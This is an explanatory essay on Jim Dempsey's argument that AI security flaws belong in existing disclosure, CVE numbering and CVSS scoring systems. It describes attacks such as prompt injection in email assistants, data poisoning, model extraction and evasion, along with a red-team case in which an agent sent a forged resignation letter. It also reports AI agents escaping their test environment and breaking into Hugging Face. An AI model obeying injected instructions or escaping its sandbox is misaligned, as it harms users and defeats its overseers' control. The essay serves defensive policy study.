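# Jim Dempsey on Handling AI Vulnerabilities through Existing Disclosure and Information-Sharing Systems

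## The existing disclosure system and Dempsey's claim that it covers AI

Companies and governments have spent decades building a system for handling software security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker, the maker prepares a fix, the flaw gets a number in public databases, and users install the update. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have security flaws, some of an unfamiliar kind, and policymakers have had to decide whether to handle those flaws through the same system or a separate one. Jim Dempsey, an American lawyer who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for using the existing system.

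### Dempsey and his texts

Dempsey's background is in law and public policy. "I do Technology Policy. I don't do technology," he said around mid-2023 in *The Far Reaching Risks of the Emerging Framework for AI Deployment*, a Red Clover Advisors podcast episode. He worked for the House Judiciary Committee for ten years, mostly on privacy and government surveillance. According to his IAPP profile, *Jim Dempsey*, he also held posts at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, and was executive director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. He is now managing director of the Cybersecurity Law Center at the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. When he wrote the texts discussed here, he was also a senior policy adviser at Stanford.

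Dempsey made his case most fully in November 2021, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, written with Andrew Grotto, who directed the Stanford program that Dempsey advised. The paper mainly addressed machine learning (ML), in which a system picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In July 2022 the Stanford program and a Georgetown University research centre held a workshop for academics, lawyers, officials and security staff from industry, with Dempsey as one of five organisers. The workshop led to a report by Musser, Lohn and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, published in April 2023. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on ML systems and of defences against them. Dempsey explained the report to a wider audience that same month in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, on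 the national security site Lawfare.

The 2023 report has 17 authors and makes recommendations that a majority of the workshop's participants supported. Its authors say they do not each endorse every recommendation, so a statement in the report is evidence of what the group could accept. Dempsey's paper with Grotto and the articles under his own name are safer guides to what he thinks.

### How an ordinary flaw travels

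A vulnerability, in the definition Musser and colleagues adopt, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router lets in anyone who types an overlong password. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the researcher tells the manufacturer privately and delays publication so that the manufacturer can prepare a fix. Many manufacturers run a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which publishes rules on which products researchers may test, which techniques are off limits, where to send a report and how long to wait before going public. US anti-hacking law can punish people who probe someone else's computer without authorisation, and a VDP often provides that authorisation. Some firms also pay for reports through what is called a bug bounty.

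The manufacturer's engineers reproduce the flaw, work out which products it affects and write a patch. Under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the manufacturer itself, assigns the flaw a unique number called a CVE identifier. Analysts rate its severity from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The manufacturer then publishes the flaw along with the patch, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds further analysis to the CVE entry. The router's owners may or may not then install the update.

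Official descriptions divide this process differently. The Department of Defense lists five steps, and an international forum of incident-response teams lists six. Dempsey and Grotto find discovery, analysis and response at the core of all of them. The response can be remediation, which removes the flaw, or mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes an attack less likely or less harmful. They also warn that disclosure only brings in reports. Some organisations open a VDP or a bug bounty without the staff to handle the reports they receive.

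The existing disclosure system was already large and fairly settled when Dempsey made his proposal. The National Vulnerability Database held 165,474 entries in June 2021 and was adding about 1,500 a month. Organisations had at first feared what outside researchers might find, but the Pentagon launched the US government's first bug bounty in 2016, and a directive has required federal agencies to publish disclosure policies since September 2020. Dempsey proposes handling AI flaws through this process, which already has rules, established practices and legal backing.

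### Which flaws are at issue

"AI vulnerabilities" has come to mean both flaws that AI finds in conventional software and flaws in AI systems themselves. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure and turn them into working attacks without expert help. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses this development. Dempsey's argument concerns the second kind of flaw, which can be in a trained model or in the way the model interacts with the software around it.

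Dempsey and Grotto list five types of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. One team reported that changing only one pixel per image caused errors in three neural networks on 69, 72 and 64 per cent of the images it tested. Other researchers got malicious files past an AI-based antivirus product by appending text strings from a popular video game, which the product had learned to treat as harmless.

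Data poisoning happens earlier in a system's life. The attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, which causes errors in its later answers. Dempsey and Grotto give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations and was sending racist tweets within hours of its launch.

The remaining types of attack on the 2021 list reveal confidential information about a model or its training data. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many legitimate queries and builds a copy from the answers. Model inversion reconstructs training data, or something close to it, such as a face that matches a given name. Membership inference determines whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. Researchers demonstrated membership inference against models built with commercial Amazon and Google services, using only queries to the models.

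The working paper appeared a year before ChatGPT and does not cover prompt injection, which later became the best-known attack. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a large language model (LLM) treats as an instruction. Dempsey (2023), in *Generative AI*, a paper on LLMs, gives the example of an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message with instructions to forward the most interesting recent emails to the attacker and then delete them, and the assistant follows them. On the podcast, Dempsey compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The mechanism is similar, but the solution to SQL injection, sending commands and data to the database separately, does not work for an LLM, which takes in both as one stream of text.

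Prompt injection also provides an early test of his thesis. According to the same paper, the company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and public descriptions appeared by September. The report therefore reached an AI vendor through ordinary disclosure, without a special AI institution. But no lasting fix followed, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, users got past its safeguards within hours.

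### The argument, step by step

Dempsey argues that flaws in AI models already fall within the existing practice of vulnerability research, disclosure and management. He reasons that AI models are software, and that attacks on them damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and information systems, meaning that private data gets out, data or outputs become wrong, or a system stops being usable. Cybersecurity, on this account, consists of protecting those three properties.

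The opening premise is hard to dispute as a description. A trained model is a body of numbers that ordinary programs load and run, usually alongside other software that has nothing to do with AI. Dempsey concluded from this in 2023 that a company that builds an LLM into its products takes on the model's weaknesses, as it would with any other supplier's code. But the premise doesn't account for how those weaknesses arise. A programmer can usually point to the faulty lines behind a conventional bug, whereas Musser and colleagues note that AI flaws generally derive from a complex interaction between training data and training algorithm, which makes some of them hard to predict before training is complete.

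The second premise needs checking attack by attack.

| Attack | Property it harms | How |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | The model gives a wrong answer to an altered input |
| Data poisoning | Integrity | Corrupt training data distorts later answers |
| Model inversion | Confidentiality | Private training data, or a likeness of it, leaks |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | The attacker learns that a record was in the training data |
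| Model extraction | Confidentiality, then often integrity | The attacker obtains the model and can rehearse evasion on the copy |
| Prompt injection | Any of the three | The email attack leaks messages, overrides the developer's instructions and destroys mail |

Dempsey and Grotto sort the first four themselves. They are less definite about model extraction. They grant that training a substitute model to attack the original may have no direct counterpart in older cybersecurity, but maintain that the result is still an attack on one of the three properties. The entries for extraction and prompt injection are based on their method, since they did not sort those cases themselves.

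In their account, attacks on AI can affect availability indirectly. An attacker may make a system's answers unreliable without touching the machine it runs on, and an operator who can no longer trust the answers may have to switch the system off. Dempsey returned to this on the podcast with the example of a fighter pilot whose display draws on AI. Once the pilot starts second-guessing the screen, he said, the technology is no longer useful, and the attacker needed only to introduce doubt. The host remarked that security work had mostly focused on confidentiality and availability. If Dempsey is right, AI shifts the focus to integrity, which most security teams have the least experience protecting.

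The argument about integrity could also apply too broadly. Models often give wrong answers with no attacker present, and if every wrong answer were a breach of integrity, every error and biased decision would belong in the disclosure system. Dempsey and Grotto prevent this by limiting the paper to flaws that an adversary may exploit on purpose. They say unintentional failures are a separate question. Their argument depends heavily on this limit, which leaves borderline cases where people can dispute what counts as an attack.

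Even if every premise is granted, the argument establishes only who is responsible for handling an AI flaw. It does not establish that the usual tools will work, since a flaw may expose private data and still have no patch. Dempsey and Grotto concede in their closing lines that disclosure "may not be a great fit for all types of AI/ML vulnerabilities", and they are openly unsure whether the numbering and scoring schemes can adapt. They defend a presumption in favor of starting from existing laws, standards and practice, and adding to them only where AI raises an issue they do not cover.

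The 2022 workshop reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Participants thought the existing mechanisms were probably broad enough for many types of AI flaw, and did not think AI flaws were different enough to justify separate processes. Dempsey, writing for himself, called the assumption that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity "the starting point."

### Against a separate policy area for AI

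Dempsey opposes a separate regime more firmly than he trusts any one tool. In the Lawfare article, he says that he and Grotto "vigorously argued against siloing AI security in its own governance and policy vertical". They cite a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which had already urged that cybersecurity best practices be carried over to AI wherever they apply.

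Part of the reasoning is about how attacks happen. An intruder can steal a model through a conventional security hole or lock up training data with ransomware. An attacker can also use a flaw in a model to get into a system that nobody thinks of as AI. If one office handles AI and another handles everything else, each is likely to see only part of such an attack. The other part of the reasoning is about law. In 2023 Dempsey could not see what a law on AI security would contain, or how it would differ from the cybersecurity law already taking shape.

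Judging an AI flaw takes expertise that most security staff lack, so Dempsey's co-authors, Musser and colleagues, caution organisations against giving the work to existing teams without more training and resources. Several workshop participants thought that AI flaws resembled algorithmic bias more than software bugs. These problems don't require a separate regime, but a company could adopt Dempsey's position on paper by adding "AI" to its security department's remit and be no safer.

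A more recent objection concerns AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. FDD (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes agents as software programs, as Dempsey would, but finds that existing frameworks do not fully address the national security vulnerabilities they introduce. Dempsey could accept both statements and argue for extending the frameworks to fill the gaps. Still, the comment illustrates that classifying AI models as software does little by itself to show that existing frameworks are adequate for them.

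### Why name AI if it is already covered

The 2021 paper recommends that organisations amend their disclosure policies, or declare how they interpret them, to explicitly include AI models, algorithms and training data. This is in tension with the main claim. If existing policies already cover AI flaws, the amendment should be redundant, and singling AI out may encourage the habit that the paper argues against.

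Dempsey and Grotto address this difficulty in a footnote and again in their conclusion. They agree that, in principle, no cybersecurity policy should have to mention AI. They want policies to mention it "for now" because few people were aware that AI systems had security flaws, and because officials tended to treat anything concerning AI as a separate matter. President Biden's long and technical cybersecurity order of May 2021 did not mention AI, and a reader who did the same could conclude that the order did not cover it. Dempsey and Grotto add that where one policy names AI and another does not, nobody should infer that the second excludes it. Courts do sometimes draw that kind of inference when one clause mentions a thing and another does not. Their answer is coherent, but it depends on the explicit wording being temporary, and they offer no test for when it can be removed.

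The paper's evidence for the lack of awareness was a Microsoft survey from around 2020. Of the 28 organisations surveyed, which included Fortune 500 companies, smaller firms, non-profits and government bodies, 25 lacked the tools to protect their ML systems and to detect and respond to attacks on them. The sample was small and predates the spread of LLMs, so it isn't reliable evidence about organisations today. The finding also concerns tools rather than awareness, so it doesn't directly support the paper's claim that too many organisations were "oblivious".

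At the 2022 workshop, Dempsey informally asked whether anyone doubted that AI systems in real use were vulnerable to malicious compromise. The participants from industry and government all agreed that the problem was real. Some added that attackers did not yet prefer to target the AI because digital systems had so many other vulnerabilities.

### His statements since 2023

In his *Generative AI* paper, Dempsey made vulnerability management one of five criteria for judging LLMs. He wrote that developers should look for flaws before release and issue frequent updates afterwards. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, commissioned the paper and, in *New Paper Explains Security & Privacy Risks of Large Language Models*, presented it as a way for industry to avoid regulation that would stifle innovation. But on the podcast Dempsey called OpenAI and Microsoft irresponsible for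 releasing products they knew were open to attack, and he favours more legal liability for software makers.

Since then he has mostly written and taught about cybersecurity law in general, and his argument about disclosure still rests on the texts from 2021 to 2023. His recent work takes the same approach. In October 2026 he spoke at IAPP's *Cybersecurity Law in the Age of AI*, a full-day workshop that treated AI as a supply-chain risk and covered how buyers should examine an AI developer's security practices.

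Later that month, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* discussed events that fit the 2021 scheme less well. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reports of similar behaviour by other companies' products followed, and one account put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. Dempsey describes this as misaligned behaviour, with no outside attacker manipulating the agents. Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion of the kind that cybersecurity law has long dealt with, but for OpenAI the event was an unintentional failure, a category the 2021 paper had set aside.

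## Coordinated disclosure when a flaw has no patch

Coordinated disclosure delays publication on the assumption that the vendor can use the time to fix the flaw. Dempsey and Grotto point out that many AI flaws have no known fix. A developer may be unable even to mitigate such a flaw, however long the researcher waits. In that case, the delay only leaves users exposed to a problem they don't know about.

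### Why models are hard to repair

Removing a flaw from a trained model usually means training it again. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can cost too much to be practical, and that the new model may do worse on ordinary inputs and may contain new flaws. It is also unclear what counts as a patch. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of when a model no longer has a given flaw, but a model can meet some of those definitions and still have the flaw.

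A flaw in how the model works with other software is easier to repair, and filtering the inputs may be enough. But a filter can be so narrow that it blocks only one form of an attack. In 2019, researchers used strings from a video game to disguise malicious files from Cylance's antivirus product. Blocking those strings would not have fixed the other features that the model had wrongly learned to treat as signs of a safe file.

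Dempsey and Grotto cite a 2020 paper by Lei Wu and Zhanxing Zhu, who found that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others that the attacker has never queried. A researcher who publishes such an attack after one vendor has dealt with it may therefore help attackers target other vendors' models. But Musser and colleagues note that some organisations retrain their models continually or adapt a shared model for each device, and the resulting versions can differ so much that an attack or mitigation that works on one fails on another. The researcher has to test each version to find out whether the attack or mitigation works on it.

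Dempsey and Grotto use defensive distillation as their example of a failed repair. Developers train a second neural network on the probability estimates of the first, to make the second less sensitive to small changes in the input. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published three new attacks that succeeded every time against networks with and without the defence.

That example predates today's language models, but developers have not found a complete fix for prompt injection either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to attack its agent, which operates a web browser for a user, and rewarded the model for attacks that worked. In one attack, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation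 letter in the user's name. OpenAI retrained the agent against newly discovered attacks and gave all users the new version. This resembles ordinary patching, except that OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was similarly pessimistic that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He recommended thinking of an LLM as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

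The results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In November, Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reported research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times. The number of attacks a company has found is therefore a poor measure of how safe its product is, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's retraining failed.

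### Whether to keep an unpatchable flaw secret

Participants in the 2022 workshop discussed at length what the lack of a patch means for disclosure, and Musser and colleagues record the disagreement in an endnote. One participant thought unpatchable flaws might call for more secrecy, since publishing a flaw that nobody can fix makes attacks more likely. Another argued that secrecy benefits society mainly by encouraging vendors to produce patches, so the case for it is weaker when no patch is possible, and users should hear about the flaw in time to protect themselves. The group agreed that AI strains parts of the disclosure process but reached no consensus on whether or how to change it.

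The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because users and attackers need different information. A company whose email assistant obeys instructions hidden in messages can restrict what the assistant may do without seeing the text of a working attack, which is what an attacker wants. Workshop participants accepted something like this distinction when they discussed transparency in general. They widely supported telling people when a high-risk AI system is making decisions about them, but many objected to publishing every vulnerability. The distinction is harder to draw for prompt injection, where a description of the weakness may be most of what an attacker needs.

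A vendor can also partly protect users without a complete fix, which weakens the argument for early publication. OpenAI's update did not end prompt injection, but it gave users some protection against attacks the company had found. A short delay can be worthwhile if the vendor uses it to prepare a mitigation, though an indefinite delay is much harder to justify.

Musser and colleagues say part of the confusion arises because machine-learning engineers seldom make the distinctions that security staff make between the terms "patching", "remediation" and "mitigation". Remediation includes taking a system out of service, so an operator who is willing to give up the system can remediate even a flaw that nobody can patch.

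### Running a system with a known flaw

Dempsey and Grotto accept that managing AI flaws may have to focus on limiting the damage. They also expect more cases in which the best course is not to deploy a model, or to withdraw it until there is reason to trust it. They point to an "AI Suitability Test" proposed by the researcher Marcus Comiter, which weighs an application's value against how easily someone could attack it and how much harm would follow. The test also considers what would be lost by going without AI and what alternatives are available. It can lead to full autonomous use, limited use under human oversight or no use.

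They then ask whether developers and users should assume that all models are vulnerable, even without a specific report, because so many share flaws with no known fix. They are reluctant to rule machine learning out of safety-critical work, but they want every risk assessment to lean towards expecting the model to be vulnerable. This is sensible advice, though it makes disclosure less useful, because an operator who already assumes a model is vulnerable learns from a report mainly how easy an attack is and what it can reach.

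Musser and colleagues, including Dempsey, were less confident that operators would withdraw flawed systems. They expected developers to leave more of them online when they could not patch them, and noted that administrators already do this with conventional software when an update is difficult or slow. Removing a model from a complex system can also have effects that are hard to predict. In line with that expectation, OpenAI kept its browser agent available and advised users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to check confirmation requests carefully. David C is closer to Dempsey and Grotto's position, arguing that a system may be a poor use for an LLM if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

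Mitigations can fail too. David C prefers fixed limits on what a system can do over attempts to screen out malicious text. For instance, while an assistant is reading email from strangers, it should have no access to tools the strangers could not use themselves. But Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a conference talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel described limits of this general kind failing. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the ones the agent needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it.

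Fogel also discussed a rule from Meta that an agent acting without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He called the rule helpful, but said researchers had shown attacks that work with only two. People can report the flaws behind such attacks, and vendors can often fix them, so disclosure remains useful for the software around a model even when the model itself has no patch.

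The law may give vendors a further reason to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has alleged in several cases that a company's failure to deal with reported flaws was an unfair practice. Dempsey and Grotto think this approach, together with negligence and product liability law, may lead vendors to change or withdraw products after a warning. It is unclear how this approach would apply to a flaw with no known fix, and Musser and colleagues note that the FTC's authority over data security is uncertain.

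### What outside researchers can see and do

Disclosure depends on outsiders finding flaws, but they often have little information about AI systems. A researcher may not know which model a product uses, or even which of its functions involve AI. The researcher can then only send inputs and study the outputs, and Dempsey and Grotto expect this to limit what researchers find. More openness would help both researchers and attackers. Knowing which dataset a developer used would help someone judge a model's reliability, but it would also help someone planning to poison that dataset. Limits on the number of queries make a model harder to copy, but also harder to test for bias. Dempsey and Grotto believe openness and security can reinforce each other, but they call the tension "undeniable" and do not say how to balance the two.

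In OpenAI's work on its browser agent, the attacking model could read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. The company counts this as an advantage over outside attackers. Independent researchers also lack this access. A vendor could give it to selected researchers under agreed rules, although the vendor would then be choosing its own examiners.

Researchers also face legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation and causing unauthorised damage to one. A VDP reduces this risk by giving researchers permission in advance. The Supreme Court reduced the risk further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people who are entitled to access information do not violate the CFAA merely by using it in a way that a company's terms forbid. In 2022 the Justice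 Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research.

The CFAA is an awkward fit for attacks on AI. Someone who extracts private data through ordinary queries to a public chatbot may not have gained unauthorised access. But the law defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity of data or a system, which could cover some attacks that make a model give wrong answers.

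Musser and colleagues nevertheless advised against amending the law to cover attacks on AI. They feared that a new offence would be too broad, a long-standing complaint about the CFAA, and thought other laws already covered most malicious attacks. They cited a 2018 experiment in which a few pieces of tape made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. If someone did this on a real road and hurt bystanders, prosecutors might struggle to use the CFAA but could probably charge a form of endangerment. Wire fraud law could cover many attacks that cause financial loss. Musser and colleagues preferred to see how courts handled such cases before changing the law. Their advice avoids creating new liability for researchers but leaves researchers dependent on each vendor's permission.

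### A flaw shared by several vendors

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden sentence makes one company's email assistant forward private messages. The same sentence works on two competitors' assistants and on a freely downloadable model that hundreds of smaller firms have built into their products. The researcher should tell all three companies and the model's developer at the same time, because a warning to one would protect only its customers. The smaller firms are harder to warn because the researcher may not know who they are, and a message to hundreds of firms is unlikely to stay private.

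A complete fix may never come, so the researcher cannot wait for one. It would make more sense to set a deadline for mitigations, such as restricting the assistants' ability to forward mail, and then warn users publicly while keeping the sentence that triggers the attack private for longer. If attackers were already using that sentence, there would be little reason to delay the warning.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal for handling AI flaws that they wrote with 32 others from fields including security, law and machine learning. They say that many researchers either do not report the flaws they find or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Under the proposal, a researcher would complete a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policies it violates.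 For a flaw in a model's outputs, the report should also state how often the bad output appears, since the same prompt may not produce it every time.

The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to model developers, hosting services, app makers, government agencies and others affected. The researcher would not have to find the hundreds of smaller firms, although the center would still have to identify them. The center would also decide how long to wait before publication and consider requests for more time to prepare mitigations. Longpre and Appel do not propose a standard delay or explain what the center should do when no adequate mitigation is expected.

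The proposal also asks vendors for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke the vendor's testing rules. Vendors' terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter legitimate testing. Cohen and Sherrets, who co-wrote the paper, support the proposal in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* and present it as an extension of the VDP model. Their employer, HackerOne, runs disclosure and bug bounty programs, so it stands to gain if vendors adopt the proposal. HackerOne has also urged the Justice Department to extend its protection for good-faith security research to AI research. A safe harbour from one vendor would not cover tests on another's model, so the researcher in the example would need permission from several companies.

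The proposal supports Dempsey's view that software security offers the right practices to build on, but it also covers harms that involve no attacker, such as bad mental health advice, whereas Dempsey and Grotto limited their paper to deliberate attacks. It would also create a body specifically for AI, which is hard to reconcile with Dempsey's opposition to separate AI governance. Coordinating reports among several parties is already part of ordinary disclosure, and an existing coordinator could take on the work if it hired people able to assess AI flaws.

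## Identifying, numbering and scoring AI flaws

A coordinator who warns several companies about the same flaw needs a name for it that they all recognise. In ordinary software, that name is the CVE identifier. Dempsey and Grotto wanted AI flaws to have identifiers too, but were unsure how well the existing schemes would suit them.

### What a flaw needs to get a number

A CVE identifier normally refers to one flaw in one product. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists general types of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. If two web browsers each have a buffer overflow, each flaw gets its own CVE identifier.

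In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning flaws also got CVE identifiers. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Under the CVE rules of the time, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had to accept an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner did. It was expected to accept an issue that violated the product's security policy, and it could accept any other new report with a negative impact. Two flaws got separate numbers only if a developer could fix one without fixing the other. The product also had to be publicly available or open to licensing. Spring and colleagues found nothing in these rules that excluded AI flaws, but the rules are hard to apply to them.

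It can be difficult to say whether there is a flaw at all. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify the wearer. Wearing them arguably violates a security policy when someone on a watch list does it to get past a camera, but it doesn't when a shopper's sunglasses confuse a photo app. The answer depends on how the operator uses the model, which the model's developer may not know. The CVE program generally lets the product's owner decide whether there is a flaw.

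But an AI product may have several owners. Musser and colleagues point out that one organisation may own the base model, another the fine-tuned version (a copy with further training for a particular task) and a third a patent on the training algorithm. If a bank's chatbot reveals customers' data, the supplier that fine-tuned the model may blame the base model, while the base model's developer blames the fine-tuning. The rule about separate fixes offers some guidance. One number makes sense if retraining the base model would remove the flaw from every copy, but if each supplier has to retrain its own copy, the copies probably need separate numbers.

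The affected product is also harder to specify. AI flaws depend on training data, so two companies that train the same algorithm on different data can end up with different flaws. A record that gives only the software's name and version would not distinguish them. If a company retrains its model continually, a flaw may disappear before anyone finishes recording it. The 2020 rules set no minimum lifetime for a product, though Spring and colleagues thought some versions were too short-lived to be worth numbering. Other models last for years. One object-detection model they examined had been available since 2016.

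### Algorithms that nobody owns

Spring and colleagues tested the rules on a warning that CERT/CC had published without a CVE identifier. It concerned gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft inputs that make a classifier trained this way give wrong answers.

Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no vendor to accept or reject the report. Spring and colleagues argued that the flaw could still qualify, because an attacker who drives the error rate above what an operator tolerates has violated a security policy. The rules called for a single identifier covering every affected product, because no one knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. The program had already done this for a weakness in MD5, a cryptographic algorithm. Careless handling of decimal arithmetic can also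 make software insecure, but programmers know how to do it safely, so each program that gets it wrong receives its own identifier.

Under a strict reading of the rules, the flaw qualified for a CVE identifier, but several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts thought it belonged in the catalogue of weakness types instead. Not every model trained this way is exposed to attackers, and many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, which nobody could do here.

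A trained model was a better candidate for numbering because it has a version, can persist for years and usually has an owner. Spring and colleagues gave the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A number for gradient descent could come only with general advice, but a number for this flaw could come with specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools a heat sensor is harder to make.

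But at the time every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have come with an open CVE entry. Researchers might have become less willing to share models if they saw an entry as a mark against their work. Spring and colleagues estimated that model flaws would add no more than several hundred entries a year. This estimate is hard to reconcile with their remark that models would need several orders of magnitude more identifiers than algorithms. They made no firm recommendation on numbering.

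### Scoring the severity

Analysts using CVSS judge how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do in a reasonable worst case. When Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent flaw, they assumed that an attacker could act over a network, automate the attack and succeed without a login or any help from a user. They rated the harm to integrity as high because the model gives wrong answers, and the harm to availability as high because the model might be steering a car that then crashes. The score was 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality.

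An algorithm can be part of almost anything, so its worst case is nearly always a disaster. Spring and colleagues expected most trained models to score above 9.0 on CVSS for the same reason. If nearly every AI flaw is rated critical, the scores can't help a security team decide which to handle first. Spring and colleagues suspected that the problem was CVSS itself, which people who work with medical devices and industrial control systems had already complained about. They preferred a method that takes account of who is making the decision.

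Dempsey and Grotto drew on this analysis. They thought identifiers might be feasible, since any CNA could start issuing them, but that scoring would be harder. They did not think disclosure needed to wait for either. That seems right for a single report to one vendor, because the vendor can act on it without an identifier or an agreed score.

### Why numbers still matter

Numbering matters more when an organisation has thousands of flaws to track. A scanner that detects a particular version of the Apache web server can look up the CVE identifiers for that version and alert the operator to update. Dempsey and Grotto expected the federal government's plans for automated checks to work this way. They also noted that people often interpret a contractual requirement to patch "all known vulnerabilities" as covering everything in the NVD, and therefore everything with a CVE identifier. Under that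 interpretation, a supplier could meet the requirement without patching any AI flaw that lacks an identifier.

This is a reason to include AI flaws in the system, but it also makes some of them awkward to include. A supplier that promised to fix every numbered flaw cannot keep that promise if a flaw has no patch. CERT/CC's analysts had raised much the same concern about gradient descent. Contracts would have to accept mitigating the flaw or withdrawing the product as a response.

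Operators also have little use for a flaw's number if they can't tell whether a product contains the flawed model. Vendors rarely reveal which algorithm or model they use, and in 2020 organisations often left models out of their inventories. Dempsey and Grotto suggested that the government fund research or convene a working group on how to handle AI flaws routinely without a numbering system. This was a sensible precaution, although it would have meant developing a procedure specifically for AI.

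### Two records compared

Dempsey and Grotto listed several CVE entries related to machine learning, but some were flaws in the software around models, which the CVE program had always covered. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one NVD entry about a flaw in a model itself, CVE-2019-20634. A flaw in Apple's Face ID that Spring and colleagues had pointed to may have been another. Apple fixed it by improving its machine-learning models but released no details.

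CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter, made by the security company Proofpoint, that wrote spam scores into message headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the filter's model and use it to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. In the terms of the 2021 paper, this is model extraction followed by evasion.

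CVE-2025-32711 is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces CVE and NVD records, lists it as a command injection flaw that lets an outsider obtain information over a network.

| | Proofpoint filter | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Proofpoint | Microsoft |
| Who assigned the number | MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE program | Microsoft, as a CNA |
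| Published | 30 March 2020 | 11 June 2025 |
| Score | 3.7 (low) | 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft; 7.5 (high) from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD |
| Weakness type | Incorrect comparison | Injection |
| Affected version | Up to 8 September 2019 | None given |
| Fix | Customers change their settings | Microsoft marks an official fix |

Proofpoint, which owns the filter, gave the flaw its low score. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists a "revised" score of 3.7, which also appears in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. Proofpoint counted a slight loss of confidentiality, because the filter leaks the scores it gives emails, and no loss of integrity. But the attack is meant to make the filter misjudge malicious email. Counting even a slight loss of integrity would raise the CVSS score to 4.8, which is "medium".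 Spring and colleagues had rated the same kind of harm, a wrong classification, as high.

Proofpoint also disputed the practical danger. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a second scoring engine that changed in real time and differed for each recipient, so a copy of the model would soon be out of date. But it accepted that all versions of the product were affected. It responded with two measures that do not change the model: advising customers to block mail to non-existent addresses, since the bounce messages could reveal the scores, and letting them remove the scores from headers.

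The NVD entry links to Proofpoint's response but does not describe the company's objections or the recommended settings. It gives a date instead of the usual version number, and does not identify which version of the model the researchers copied. The original CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a", so a program that relied on those fields could not have matched the flaw to any product.

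The Copilot record is better on this point because it names the vendor and product in machine-readable fields. But it omits the underlying model, how the attack worked, when the service was vulnerable, and whether a reworded attack would still succeed, which matters for a prompt injection. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had no patch to install and no version to check. The entry records that a problem existed and that Microsoft addressed it, but customers can't verify the fix.

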